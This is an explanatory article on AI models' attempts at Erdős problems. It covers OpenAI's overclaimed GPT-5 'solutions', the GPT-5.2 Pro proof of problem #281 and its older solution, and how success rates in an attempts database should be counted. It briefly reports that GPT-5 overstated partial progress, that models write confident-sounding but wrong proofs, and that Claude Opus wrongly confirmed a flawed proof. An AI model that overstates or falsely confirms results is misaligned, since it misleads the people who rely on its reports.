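# The January 2026 database of AI attempts on Erdős problems and the underreporting of failures

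## What are the Erdős problems, and how is AI work on them tracked?

The Erdős problems are questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed or made popular, mostly in number theory (roughly, the study of whole numbers) and combinatorics (counting and arranging things). An online catalogue lists more than a thousand of them. Since 2025, AI companies and hobbyists have been trying to solve them with large language models such as ChatGPT, which learn from huge amounts of text and can write attempted proofs. Successes get much more attention than failures, so it is hard to say how often the models succeed. In January 2026, Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven published *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a database that records both failed and successful attempts.

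### Erdős and Bloom's catalogue

Erdős traveled for years at a time, staying with friends, and posed problems throughout his papers and letters. He often promised money to the first solver, from $10 or $25 for a modest question to thousands of dollars for one he thought hard or important (Quanta Magazine, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 2026). He wrote more than 1,500 papers, and for decades nobody collected the questions in them.

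Thomas Bloom, an English mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting the problems in 2023 for his own use, because he had trouble keeping track of which had been solved and which had been forgotten. He put a couple of hundred on a website, Erdős Problems, using ChatGPT to write the code, and kept adding more. In August 2025 he opened comment threads, and a community formed there. Its regulars included Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, arguably the best-known living mathematician, and Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service.

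The catalogue is Bloom's personal selection of interesting problems and does not aim to be complete. He includes a problem if Erdős offered a prize for it or put it in a standalone published list, but he usually leaves out passing questions, such as "can this be improved?" after a technical lemma. He also rewrites some of the statements to make them easier to follow.

In January 2026 the site listed 1,179 problems and classified 483 of them (41%) as solved, according to *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google DeepMind. Both numbers change as Bloom adds problems and other people solve them, so any percentage of "the Erdős problems" needs a date. *Erdős problems in the AI era*, by Willems, counts 1,221 problems in the site's data file as of 17 October 2026, 576 of them resolved.

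### What "open" means

Every problem on the site has a status, but one marked "open" may already have been solved. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Sawhney and Sellke (2025) give a working definition of "open" as meaning that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and did not find one. Bloom tells visitors not to assume that an "unsolved" problem is in fact unsolved, and to search the literature before putting serious effort into it.

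Mehtaab Sawhney was a mathematician at Columbia University when he did this work. Earlier, as a graduate student, he had spent some time on problem #490 and recommended it to fellow students as a beautiful question. He eventually found that a 1976 paper, unhelpfully titled "On a problem of P. Erdős", had already settled it.

Solutions are overlooked for fairly ordinary reasons. Erdős and two co-authors posed #1043 in 1958 along with 15 other problems. Christian Pommerenke answered it three years later in a brief comment between two theorems. Most of the proof was in an earlier paper in German, and the standard review of his article did not mention the answer. The paper that settles #515 treats a more general question in different vocabulary and mentions neither Erdős nor his problem. Feng and colleagues found the answer to #1089 in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seemed unaware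 that they had solved an Erdős problem.

Of the 645 problems that Willems groups as open or unresolved, 593 are completely open. The other 52 have narrower labels, such as "falsifiable" (25 problems), for questions that a single finite counterexample could settle. Anyone counting progress on "open" problems must first decide which of these labels to include, a question Huschenbeth (2026) raised in February in *Open Erdös Problems Milestone*.

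Tao says the problems also span several orders of magnitude in difficulty, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. The hardest are conjectures that whole research fields have grown around. Erdős offered $5,000 for one of them, which says that any set of whole numbers whose reciprocals add up to infinity must contain arbitrarily long arithmetic progressions, meaning evenly spaced runs like 5, 11, 17, 23. Mathematicians had no proof even for runs of three until 2020, when Bloom and Olof Sisask found one.

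Hardly anyone has tried the questions at the bottom. Problem #397 turned out to be a variant of an exercise from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. An obscure problem can stay on the list for fifty years because few people have worked on it. There is also little reward for doing so, since a solution is rarely worth submitting to a journal, as Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* noted, and other mathematicians rarely cite it.

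In August 2026 the research group Epoch AI asked Bloom to pick the unsolved problems he considered both significant and difficult. He chose 68, about a tenth of those still unsolved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes the choice as highly subjective. A count of solved Erdős problems is thus hard to interpret, because ten solutions could be ten exercises or ten major theorems.

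### The October 2025 announcement

The loose meaning of "open" led to a public embarrassment before AI models had solved many of the problems. One evening in October 2025, Sawhney was browsing the site and found #339, which looked too approachable to have stayed unsolved. It concerns sets of whole numbers for which every sufficiently large number is a sum of at most a fixed number of members of the set. Erdős and Ronald Graham had raised it in a 100-page paper that some 700 later works cite, so searching by hand would have taken a long time. Sawhney gave a screenshot of the problem's page to OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, which returned a reference to a published solution on the first query.

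Sawhney then worked with Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently joined OpenAI, to run the same kind of search on every problem labeled "open" (685 at the end of that month). Apart from the problem itself, every prompt was identical and told GPT-5 to look online for a solution or substantial partial progress, regardless of the website's label. By their count, the search found published solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial results on ten more. The references were generally accurate, and they saw none that GPT-5 had invented, though it sometimes overstated partial progress.

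Sellke's post about this on X described the ten problems as "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. But Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that they had been open for decades. Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). He explained that GPT-5 had found papers that solved the problems, and that "open" only meant he personally did not know of such a paper. Demis Hassabis, head of the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil deleted the post, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised.

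Much of the confusion came from the phrase "found solutions", which The Decoder singled out as ambiguous. It can mean finding a proof in the existing literature or devising a new one. The literature search was useful to mathematics, as Bloom said at the time. But looking up proofs and devising them are different abilities, so a tally that combines them is a poor measure of either.

### Proofs, Lean and Aristotle

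By December 2025 people were getting language models to write new proofs, which created a different difficulty because someone has to check them. The models tend to produce confident-sounding arguments whether or not they are correct. Few people can judge an argument in a specialised area of number theory, and even they need a lot of time.

Lean, a programming language for mathematics, offers a way around part of this. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes how people write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks them mechanically. Translating an ordinary proof into this form ("formalising" it) is laborious, and AI tools now do much of the work. One such tool, Aristotle, from the start-up Harmonic, writes proofs in Lean.

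One example is Problem #728, which asks when certain numbers divide certain others. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price gave it to GPT-5.2 Pro, then OpenAI's most capable model, which produced a proof of a tightened version of the problem on 4 January 2026. Aristotle translated the proof into Lean and repaired some minor errors. Other people on the forum used more AI tools to turn the result back into readable prose and connect it to earlier research. Tao said AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", after some initial feedback. No one has found an earlier proof, although Barreto stresses that the argument closely follows older human work.

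A Lean check establishes that a proof is valid for the statement as written in Lean. People still have to judge whether the result is new and whether the statement matches what Erdős intended. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle together produced a correct answer to #397, but no proof checker could have flagged that problem's resemblance to an olympiad problem. Feng and colleagues describe how DeepMind's research agent, Aletheia, correctly solved #75 as the site listed it, after which outside experts pointed out that this was not the intended problem. Bloom had accurately copied the statement from Erdős's own paper, which contained the error.

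Formalising a proof can also make it much longer. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's famous 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The written proof was 18 pages long. Epoch AI reports that the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a full proof of a deep theorem that the paper could cite.

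### Tao's wiki

As attention and claims grew, Tao started a public page on the code-sharing site GitHub where contributors list what AI has done on Erdős problems. The page is mainly useful for distinguishing the kinds of AI contribution that the October announcement treated as the same. By February 2026, it showed that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since October. Scientific American found that most of this help was literature search.

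The categories have changed names since January. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, gives a count for each from the wiki as it stood on 4 September 2026, with data up to 30 June:

| Category on the wiki | What belongs there | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | A result with little human involvement and no comparable published work known | 57 |
| AI alongside literature | The same, but someone afterwards found comparable published work | 24 |
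| AI building on literature | Little human involvement, with comparable published work known beforehand | 37 |
| Human–AI collaboration | People contributed significantly | 116 |
| Literature search | AI helped look for earlier or related work | 77 |
| Formalisation | A proof or result written in Lean or a similar language | 184 |

A problem can appear in more than one row, since one system may find a proof and another formalise it. The second row counts rediscoveries, which are correct AI solutions to problems that someone had already solved. There are 24 of these, a lot compared with the 57 standalone results. Feng and colleagues remark that in ordinary research people very seldom prove something and then learn that it was already in print. They suspect that AI often does so here because the solutions are simple enough that earlier mathematicians saw no reason to draw attention to them.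 The division between the first two rows is provisional, because a result stays in the first unless somebody finds an earlier proof. Problem #281, which drew wide notice in January 2026, is one case where an earlier proof surfaced after the announcement.

Early on Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a proof for Problem #333 and wrote that, to the best of his and Price's knowledge, it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had resolved entirely by itself. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto acknowledged the mistake, said he had now fallen for this twice, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more thoroughly.

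That failure was recorded because it began as a public claim of success. The wiki can record others like it, since its status labels include "incorrect proof" and a label for arguments with major gaps, according to *AI and Math State of the Art* (2026), an anonymous set of slides. A few people have also posted failures deliberately. After the October search, Bloom, Tao and others began noting on the site when GPT-5 or another model had looked for an existing solution and found none, as with #689 and #990. Sawhney and Sellke call such a note a "soft certificate" that the literature probably contains no solution. People have some reason to post these notes because they save others a search.

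Failed proof attempts are less useful to other people than successful ones, and far fewer of them reach the wiki. According to the wiki's own caveats, its record of negative results is highly incomplete. The Decoder reported in January that Tao warns against using the list to estimate the tools' success rate, because people rarely report failures. The wiki lists 57 standalone results, but it doesn't record how many problems or attempts people tried in order to get them.

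## What happened with problem #281 in January 2026?

On 17 January 2026 Neel Somani posted a proof of Problem #281 that GPT-5.2 Pro had written. *Mathematicians confirm that GPT-5.2 Pro solves Erdös problem* (Hüseynzadə, 2026) identifies Somani as the founder of Eclipse, a platform for scaling the Ethereum blockchain. Tao checked the proof and entered it on the wiki as a standalone result. Soon afterwards a forum user called KoishiChan noticed that the answer followed from two much older theorems, and Tao moved the entry to the rediscoveries. The proof held up, but whether it counts as a success depends on whether rediscoveries are included.

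### The question

The problem is about covering the integers with residue classes. A residue class is the set of integers that leave a given remainder (the residue) when divided by a given number (the modulus). The even numbers are one example, and the numbers that leave remainder 1 when divided by 3 are another. The problem starts with an infinite list of moduli and one residue chosen for each. Together, the chosen classes cover some integers and miss others.

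Suppose that, whichever residues the person picks, the integers the list misses have density zero, meaning that their share of the integers from −N to N approaches zero as N grows. Does some finite stretch at the start of the list already cover nearly all integers, again whichever residues the person picks? Erdős and Graham asked this in *Old and new problems and results in combinatorial number theory* (1980).

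The exact statement starts from whole numbers n₁ < n₂ < … such that, for every choice of residues a₁, a₂, …, the integers x that satisfy none of the congruences x ≡ aᵢ (mod nᵢ) have density 0. The question is whether, for every ε > 0, there is a k such that, for every choice of residues, the integers satisfying none of the first k congruences have density less than ε. The difficulty is that the same k has to work for every choice of residues, and there are infinitely many choices.

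The uncovered share of the integers is easy to calculate when no two moduli have a common factor. With the moduli 2, 3 and 5, half of the integers lie outside the class modulo 2, two thirds of those lie outside the class modulo 3, and four fifths of those lie outside the class modulo 5. That leaves (1/2)(2/3)(4/5) = 4/15 of the integers uncovered. The answer is the same for any choice of residues, because remainders modulo 2, 3 and 5 are independent. If the list continues through all the primes, the product shrinks to zero, so a long enough list brings it below ε. Moduli that share factors are harder, because the uncovered share then depends on the residues.

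### GPT-5.2 Pro's proof

The uncovered share can only fall as k grows, but this doesn't by itself prove that the share falls to zero, even if almost nothing is uncovered in the end.

Even if every integer is eventually removed, the density of the integers left at each finite stage need not approach zero. For example, the classes of 0 modulo 10, 1 modulo 100, −1 modulo 1,000, 2 modulo 10,000 and so on eventually remove every integer. But their densities add up to only 1/10 + 1/100 + … = 1/9, so at least 8/9 of the integers remain at every finite stage. This does not answer the Erdős–Graham question in the negative, because the moduli lack the required property. If every residue is 0, the classes cover only the multiples of 10. One online commenter gave the same prompt to a DeepSeek model, which returned a short argument that made the mistake of assuming the density must approach zero. Anthropic's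 Claude Opus then wrongly confirmed that the argument was equivalent to GPT-5.2 Pro's proof.

GPT-5.2 Pro avoided the trap by working in a larger number system, the profinite integers. A profinite integer is a list of consistent remainders, one for every modulus. For example, if the remainder modulo 6 is 5, the remainder modulo 3 must be 2. Every ordinary integer gives such a list, but most lists don't come from an ordinary integer. Sets of profinite integers have a natural measure of size, called Haar measure. The whole system has measure 1, each residue class modulo n has measure 1/n, and adding a fixed number to every element of a set doesn't change the set's measure.

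For finitely many congruences, the measure of the uncovered set equals its ordinary density. Unlike density, measure must shrink to zero when the sets shrink to a set of measure zero. In the example with powers of 10, the congruences together cover every ordinary integer but leave at least 8/9 of the profinite integers uncovered.

The proof next has to show that, for any fixed choice of residues, the set U of profinite integers that escape every class has measure zero. The assumption in the problem concerns only ordinary integers, which together have measure zero, so it gives no direct information about U. The shift argument instead uses the sequence x, x + 1, x + 2, and so on, for any profinite integer x. The number x + m lies in U exactly when the ordinary integer m avoids the residue aᵢ − x modulo nᵢ for every i. Since the assumption holds for all residues, it applies to these shifted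 ones, so the sequence lands in U with frequency zero wherever it starts.

Repeatedly adding 1 spreads the sequence evenly through the profinite integers. Birkhoff's ergodic theorem, a standard result about long-run averages, then implies that for almost every starting point, the frequency of visits to U equals the measure of U. Since this frequency is zero, U has measure zero. The uncovered share therefore falls to zero as k grows, for each choice of residues.

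The k could still depend on the choice of residues, but a compactness argument rules this out. Suppose that for some ε no single k worked. Then for every k, some choice of residues would leave at least ε of the integers uncovered after k steps. Since a₁ has only finitely many possible values, infinitely many of these choices share the same a₁. Among those, infinitely many also share the same a₂, and so on. Together, these shared values form one choice of residues that leaves at least ε uncovered at every stage, which contradicts the previous step of the proof. Hence one k works for all choices, and the answer is yes.

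### How Tao checked it

Tao described the argument as a variant of the Furstenberg correspondence principle, a standard way of turning questions about the density of sets of integers into questions about measure. It relied on Birkhoff's theorem more heavily than such arguments usually do. According to Okonkwo's *GPT-5.2 Pro Independently Proves 45-Year Number Theory Conjecture*, Tao checked the argument by translating it into combinatorial language, replacing Birkhoff's theorem with the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality (a bound on how often local averages can be large), and the translated proof also worked.

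Other people used AI models as referees. Gemini 3 Pro rated the proof correct. Someone else ran GPT-5.2 Pro on it repeatedly, and the model flagged one gap and suggested avoiding it with Fatou's lemma, an inequality from graduate measure theory. Tao objected that the inequality pointed the wrong way, an error he knew well because he had just taught the course. A closer look showed that the lemma applied to the complement of U, where the direction is right.

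For each starting point x, some fraction of the first N steps lands in U. These fractions tend to 0 as N grows, but their average over all x equals the measure of U for every N. Applying Fatou's lemma to them shows only that the measure of U is at least 0, which is true of any set. For the complement of U, the fractions tend to 1 and their average is 1 minus the measure of U, so the lemma gives 1 ≤ 1 − (measure of U), and the measure of U must be zero. A proof therefore does not need Birkhoff's theorem.

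Tao was more impressed by the lack of errors than by the method. The main danger in this problem is swapping two limits, or confusing "for every choice there is a k" with "there is one k that works for every choice", and he thought earlier models would almost certainly have made one of these mistakes. He listed the result on the wiki as "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* repeated the phrase to a wider audience. The description was fair given what people knew that day. GPT-5.2 Pro had supplied the whole argument, nobody knew of a published solution, and the proof did not closely follow an older human one, as the proof of #728 had.

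But in the comment thread, he judged the problem safely within reach of a competent specialist in combinatorial ergodic theory who gave some thought to transferring it to that setting. The people who had looked at it seemed to be mostly experts in covering congruences and probabilistic combinatorics, and Erdős and Graham would not have instinctively used ergodic theory.

### The older solution

KoishiChan's approach uses no ergodic theory and starts from a theorem that Harold Davenport and Erdős published in 1936, about the integers divisible by at least one number on a list. The share of integers divisible by at least one of the first k numbers rises towards a limit as k grows. Davenport and Erdős proved that if the set of all such multiples has a density, the density equals that limit. So the gap between the finite stages and the final result seen in the example with powers of 10 cannot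 occur when every residue is 0.

The assumption in Problem #281 applies to every choice of residues, including all zeros. When the residues are all 0, the uncovered integers have density 0, so the multiples of the moduli have density 1. The 1936 theorem then implies that, for some k, the integers left uncovered by the first k moduli have density less than ε.

That handles only one choice of residues. A theorem by the mathematician C. A. Rogers extends it to the rest. Kucheriaviy (2026), in *An Analogue of Rogers' Theorem on Sieving in Commutative Rings*, states that if arithmetic progressions all contain 0, shifting them never reduces the density of their union. In the problem's terms, choosing 0 for every residue leaves the most integers uncovered.

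For example, suppose the moduli are 2 and 4. If both residues are 0, the second class adds nothing because multiples of 4 are already even, so the odd numbers, 1/2 of all integers, stay uncovered. If the residues are 0 and 1, the second class covers half of the odd numbers, and only 1/4 of the integers stay uncovered. The all-zero choice is always the worst case, so a k that works for it works for every choice, which solves the problem. The argument also proves slightly more than Erdős and Graham asked, because it uses their assumption only for residues that are all 0.

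Rogers' theorem is not hard to prove either. When the moduli are all powers of one prime, say 2, 4 and 8, the classes with remainder 0 are nested, so together they cover only what the largest covers, half of the integers. Any other choice of remainders covers at least half too, because its class modulo 2 already does. When several primes are involved, one can split each remainder into a part for each prime and reset the parts to 0 one prime at a time, and the covered share never rises.

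The result is specific to this kind of setting, as Kucheriaviy shows with an example. The example's smallest case uses the four pairs of bits 00, 01, 10 and 11, added without carrying. Together, the three subgroups {00, 10}, {00, 01} and {00, 11} cover all four pairs. Shifting the second to {10, 11} leaves 01 uncovered, so the shift reduces the coverage.

### Why nobody had made the connection

Rogers never published his theorem. It appears on three pages of *Sequences*, a 1966 book by Heini Halberstam and Klaus Roth, who wrote in a footnote that he had communicated it to them. R. J. Simpson independently proved an equivalent result in a 1986 paper on exact coverings of the integers. In a blog post on 19 January, Tao wrote that he could find only three later citations of Rogers' theorem and no copy of it online, which might explain why AI tools did not identify it either.

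Oddly, Erdős posed the problem 44 years after co-writing the 1936 paper. Tao emailed the French number theorist Gérald Tenenbaum to ask about this. Tenenbaum agreed that the two theorems settle the question immediately, and speculated that the problem's wording had changed at some point. Okonkwo reports that no other version is known. Tao thought it conceivable that Erdős did not have Rogers' theorem in mind in 1980. Five leading specialists had not known of the theorem when they wrote a 2007 paper on another Erdős problem, and cited it only because Tenenbaum told them about it.

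The episode did produce some new mathematics. Tao's post included a proof of Rogers' theorem, which prompted Kucheriaviy to work out when the theorem holds in other number systems. For orders, a class of rings that generalise the integers, it holds exactly when the ring is a Dedekind domain, meaning its ideals factor uniquely into prime ideals.

### How to count it

Tao moved #281 to the wiki's list of rediscoveries but noted that the new proof was "rather different" from the one in the literature. Contributors have formalised the result in Lean, so its correctness is not in dispute.

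Feng and colleagues classify #281 inconsistently in their January 2026 DeepMind paper. In the text, they list it with three other AI results (#333, #397 and #1026) that were announced as novel but turned out to be redundant with the literature. A footnote in the 5 February version adds that the AI solution to #281 is distinct from the published one. Their table of novel results that language models found autonomously still includes #281 among eight "autonomous resolutions".

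By the paper's definitions, #281 is a rediscovery, a category the table's caption excludes. Removing it would reduce the number of full resolutions in the table from eight to seven, a small change in absolute terms but an eighth of the total.

There is still a reasonable case for crediting the model. Fairly good evidence suggests that GPT-5.2 Pro did not take its proof from the old solution, which matters to anyone asking whether it can prove things it has not read. If the model had found that solution, it would probably have used it, since it is much shorter, and even experts had trouble finding the missing link. Other proofs may have influenced the model, as The Decoder also mentions, and the Furstenberg method is standard, but the proof is more than a disguised copy of the known solution.

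Problem #281 does not belong in a count of new theorems, because its answer already followed by a short argument from published results. The model added a second proof. Counting new theorems and counting new proofs are both legitimate if the counts are kept separate, but "AI solved an open Erdős problem" does not describe either well.

The attempts database listed yet another status for #281. Tao recommended the database on 17 January, the day Somani posted the proof, but a reader who looked up the problem around then found it still marked as unresolved, probably because nobody had updated the page.

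## What does the database of attempts record, and what does a success rate of one or two percent mean?

The attempts database records language models' answers to open problems and any reviews of those answers. In a post recommending it on 17 January, Tao (2026) put the success rate for Erdős problems "only on the level of a percentage point or two". This figure is a rough average over problems of very different difficulty, and it depends a good deal on what counts as a success.

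### Models, problems and contributors

*Problem Hunting with LLMs* credits Ivanisvili, a mathematician, with the idea for the project. He and Seven accept only attempts by the strongest models of the time: GPT Pro, GPT 5.2, Google's Gemini Deep Think, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and anything comparable. GPT-5.2 Pro made most of the attempts, so a success rate from the database mostly reflects how that one OpenAI model performed in early 2026. Weaker models would presumably have done worse.

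For Erdős problems, the database keeps the numbering of Bloom's catalogue and also draws on a companion database that Tao runs, which holds formal statements and tracks progress. The other problems come from MathOverflow, a website where professional mathematicians ask one another questions, and each of those entries links to the original discussion. Nobody curates MathOverflow questions the way Bloom curates his list, and a question there may be unanswered only because few people who could answer it saw it. A success rate over the whole database would therefore mix two quite different collections, whereas Tao's estimate was for the Erdős problems.

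Anyone who follows the project's contribution guidelines may submit an attempt or an improvement, and contributors choose which problems to try. A trial designed to measure a success rate would fix the list of problems in advance and give each one the same number of attempts. Contributors push the rate up when they prefer problems that look approachable, and also when they submit their successes and forget their failures, which is the habit Tao hoped the database would counteract.

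### The nine review labels

The community review uses nine labels. The last column below uses a strict standard, under which a success is a correct and new solution to the intended problem.

| Label | Meaning | Success by the strict standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed | Nobody has reviewed the attempt yet | Undecided |
| Flagged | Nobody has reviewed it, but someone has marked it for attention | Undecided |
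| Plausible | It looks promising but is incomplete or unverified | Undecided |
| Incorrect | It contains a mistake or invalid reasoning | No |
| Technicality | It formally addresses the statement but not the intended problem | No |
| Partial | It makes some nontrivial progress but is far from a full solution | No |
| Trivial | It follows immediately from known remarks or standard results | Usually no |
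| Known | It reproduces a known result or counterexample | No |
| Accepted | Someone has verified it as correct, with a citation | Yes, if it is also new |

These labels mix different kinds of judgment. "Incorrect" is about the reasoning, while "technicality" is about the problem's statement. Aletheia's answer to #75 would be a "technicality", since the agent correctly solved a version that Erdős had misprinted. "Known" and "trivial" are about novelty, so a fully correct proof can get either label.

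An attempt's label can also change while the proof stays the same. On 17 January a reviewer could reasonably have marked the proof of #281 "accepted". After KoishiChan pointed out the older solution, "known" would have fitted better, and a strict reviewer might have argued for "trivial" because the older solution is so short. The definitions allow such disagreements, and with only a handful of successes, a few disagreements can noticeably change the success rate.

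In March 2026 Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI tools had been really bad at making partial progress, and that they tended either to solve a problem or to fail. If so, few attempts would belong under "Partial", even among serious attempts on hard problems.

### What "solved" means on the site

Each attempt can also have a status, separate from the review labels. A status of "solved" means only that the model claimed to have solved the problem, so an attempt can be both "solved" and "incorrect" if a reviewer found a flaw in the claimed proof. *Problem Hunting with LLMs* warns against treating the attempts as verified proofs.

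Counting claimed solutions instead of correct ones could greatly inflate the success rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes 600 attempts and produces 200 claimed solutions, of which eight are correct. Counting the "solved" entries would give a success rate of 33%. The true rate would be 1.3%, and 96% of the claimed solutions would be wrong.

Review narrows the gap but does not remove it, because real successes are so rare that even a careful reviewer's occasional mistakes matter. If reviewers accepted 2% of the 192 wrong proofs, about four wrong proofs would join the eight correct ones, and a third of the accepted proofs would be wrong. Checking the proofs in Lean would catch nearly all such errors in the reasoning.

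The makers' explanation of the labels gives no totals for them, and neither Tao's post nor The Decoder's report on the database gives the number of attempts still unreviewed in January. That number affects the success rate. If, for example, eight of 600 attempts were "accepted" and 150 were "unreviewed", the rate would be 1.3% (8/600) with the unreviewed attempts counted as failures and 1.8% (8/450) with them left out. The higher figure would be right if the unreviewed attempts were as good as the others. They are probably worse, since reviewers have reason to look at promising attempts first, so the best estimate lies between the two.

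Reviewers are unlikely to clear such a backlog quickly, because at a success rate of 1.3% they have to read 75 attempts, on average, to find one that works. Later in 2026, after the release of GPT-5.5, Tao described a growing gap between how fast people could generate proofs with AI and how fast anyone could verify and digest them. He saw an early sign of this in First Proof, a challenge with a fixed set of research problems. It drew more potentially viable solutions than experts or automated tools could readily check.

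### Tao's two estimates

Tao applied his estimate of one or two percent to the more than 600 Erdős problems then open, which implies roughly 6 to 12 solutions. He called this set of contributions impressively large, but said that they were overwhelmingly at the easy end and did not suggest that the median Erdős problem was anywhere within reach.

He gave no count of successes or attempts, so the estimate is best treated as an order of magnitude. Multiplying it by 600 also assumes that the problems people had tried were typical of those they had not. If contributors had started with the most approachable problems, the rest would yield fewer than 6 to 12 successes.

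That month, The Decoder also reported Tao's estimate that only around one to two percent of the open Erdős problems were simple enough for current AI tools to solve with minimal human help. This is easy to confuse with the estimate in his post of 17 January, which has the same numbers but is about how often the tools succeed. The estimate in The Decoder covers all open problems, including those that nobody has tried.

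A success rate from a single pass tends to understate how many problems a model could solve, because the model may fail on a problem it would solve on another try. Suppose 2% of problems are within a model's reach and it solves each of those half the time. A single pass through the whole list would then have a success rate of 1%, and half of the solvable problems would still be open.

The success rate also depends on the condition of "minimal human help", because more problems are within reach if people do some of the work. Tao observed in January that the solutions AI produced alone were short and largely followed standard techniques. Moderately complicated and novel solutions came from people and AI tools working together, with the tools supplying crucial calculations or the proofs of key steps.

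This helps to explain the larger number Tao gave Patel in March, when he said that AI had helped to solve fifty-odd Erdős problems. That is far more than 12, but it includes problems to which people contributed, and it came from many users trying for months, often on the same problems. It doesn't imply that a single attempt was more likely to succeed than he had said in January.

### What counts as a success

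Even if every attempt were reviewed, the success rate would depend on which labels count as success. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 600 problems get one attempt each. Reviewers label 8 attempts "accepted", 10 "known" and 24 "partial", and the rest deserve no credit.

| What counts as a success | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Accepted" only | 8 | 1.3% |
| "Accepted" or "known" | 18 | 3.0% |
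| "Accepted", "known" or "partial" | 42 | 7.0% |

The lowest rate is a suitable measure of how often AI adds a new theorem to mathematics. A measure of how often a model can find a proof on its own should also include at least some "known" results, such as #281. But the label "known" doesn't distinguish these from proofs that the model may have reproduced from its training data. The highest rate might interest a mathematician looking for a useful start on a problem, but it is not the share of problems "solved".

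Other researchers' figures need the same care. Feng and colleagues screened 700 problems marked "open" and reported that their system had addressed 13 of them, or 1.9%. This is close to Tao's estimate but doesn't confirm it, because, as *From Solvers to Research* points out, it is not a proof-success rate. The 13 include answers that the system found in the literature, and the 700 include any problems that the website had wrongly labeled "open".

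Wrongly labeling a problem as open can make the success rate too low or too high. A strict count treats a rediscovery as a failure, even though the model solved the problem, while a loose count treats it as a success on an open problem. The cleanest remedy is to drop such problems from both the successes and the total once someone finds the earlier solution. But people search the literature hardest after an AI success, so this would remove a larger share of the successes than of the failures.

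### Eight successes in 600

To illustrate how much luck can affect a low success rate, suppose a model tries each of 600 problems once and solves eight, or 1.3%. These numbers were chosen to fit Tao's estimate and do not come from the database. If the same model tried another 600 similar problems, it might well solve five or eleven. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates reasonably compatible with the observed result.

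The Wilson interval, a standard choice when successes are rare, contains every chance p for which

|8/600 − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/600).

The square root is the standard deviation of the success rate if the true chance is p, and about 95% of outcomes fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the average. The interval runs from about 0.7% to 2.6%. Eight successes would be surprisingly many if the true chance were at the low end, where one would expect about four, give or take two, and surprisingly few if it were at the high end, where one would expect about sixteen, give or take four.

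The interval covers the whole of Tao's range, so 600 attempts are too few to tell a 1% success rate from a 2% one. They are also a poor basis for comparing models. If an older model solved 6 of 600 problems and a newer one solved 12 of another 600 that were equally hard, the newer model might seem better, but two equally capable models would show a gap at least that large more than 10% of the time. Giving both models the same 600 problems would be better. If the newer one solved all six that the older one had solved plus six more, the evidence for a real improvement would be considerably stronger.

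The interval accounts only for chance, not for reviewers' mistakes or contributors' choice of promising problems. If two of the eight solutions were later found in old papers, the strict rate would fall from 1.3% to 1.0%, a change that could not have been predicted from the original eight.

### Easy problems and hard ones

The calculation so far gives every problem the same chance, which is certainly false for the Erdős problems. For another illustration, imagine that 10% of the problems are easy and the model solves each of them with a chance of 12%. The other 90% are hard, and its chance on each of those is 0.1%. The average is

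0.10 × 12% + 0.90 × 0.1% = 1.2% + 0.09% ≈ 1.3%.

The overall rate is the same as before, but no problem in the pool has a 1.3% chance of being solved. Of the 600 problems, the 60 easy ones yield about seven solutions each pass, while the 540 hard ones yield about one every two passes. About 93% of the solutions are therefore to easy problems. The median problem is hard and has a one-in-a-thousand chance, which fits Tao's remark that the median Erdős problem was not within reach.

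In the interview with Patel, Tao compared the problems to a mountain range in the dark, with walls of three, six and fifteen feet and some mile-high cliffs. He compared the AI tools to machines that can jump two metres, higher than any human, and so reach the tops of the lowest walls, though they sometimes jump in the wrong direction. Dividing the problems into easy and hard simplifies this picture. A problem may count as easy here even if experts never seriously tried it. Tao said that almost all of the fifty or so problems solved with AI had basically no literature, because Erdős had mentioned them once or twice and perhaps a few people had tried them casually.

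Tao also said in the interview that a tool's success rate on "any given problem" was maybe 1% or 2%, and that he expected people to get about the same rate on their own favorite problems. That rate is probably too optimistic for a mathematician whose favorite problem is famous. In the invented mixture, that person's chance would be 0.1% per attempt, less than a tenth of the average, while someone who had found a neglected question with a short solution would have a 12% chance.

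The choice of problems can therefore change a success rate far more than the choice of model. With the same model, a group that tried only the easy problems would report 12%, and one that tried only the hard problems would report 0.1%. Both figures would be correct, but a reader who didn't know which problems each group had tried would conclude that the first group had a much better system.

### Trying more than once

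One way to raise the number of solved problems is to keep trying. If each attempt at a problem has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 1.3%, ten attempts give a 12% chance of at least one success and a hundred give 73%. But that calculation assumes that the chance really is 1.3% on every problem. With the mixture of easy and hard problems, repeated attempts help much less:

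| Attempts per problem | Problems solved if each has a 1.3% chance | Problems solved in the easy–hard mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 12% | 8% |
| 50 | 48% | 14% |
| 100 | 73% | 19% |

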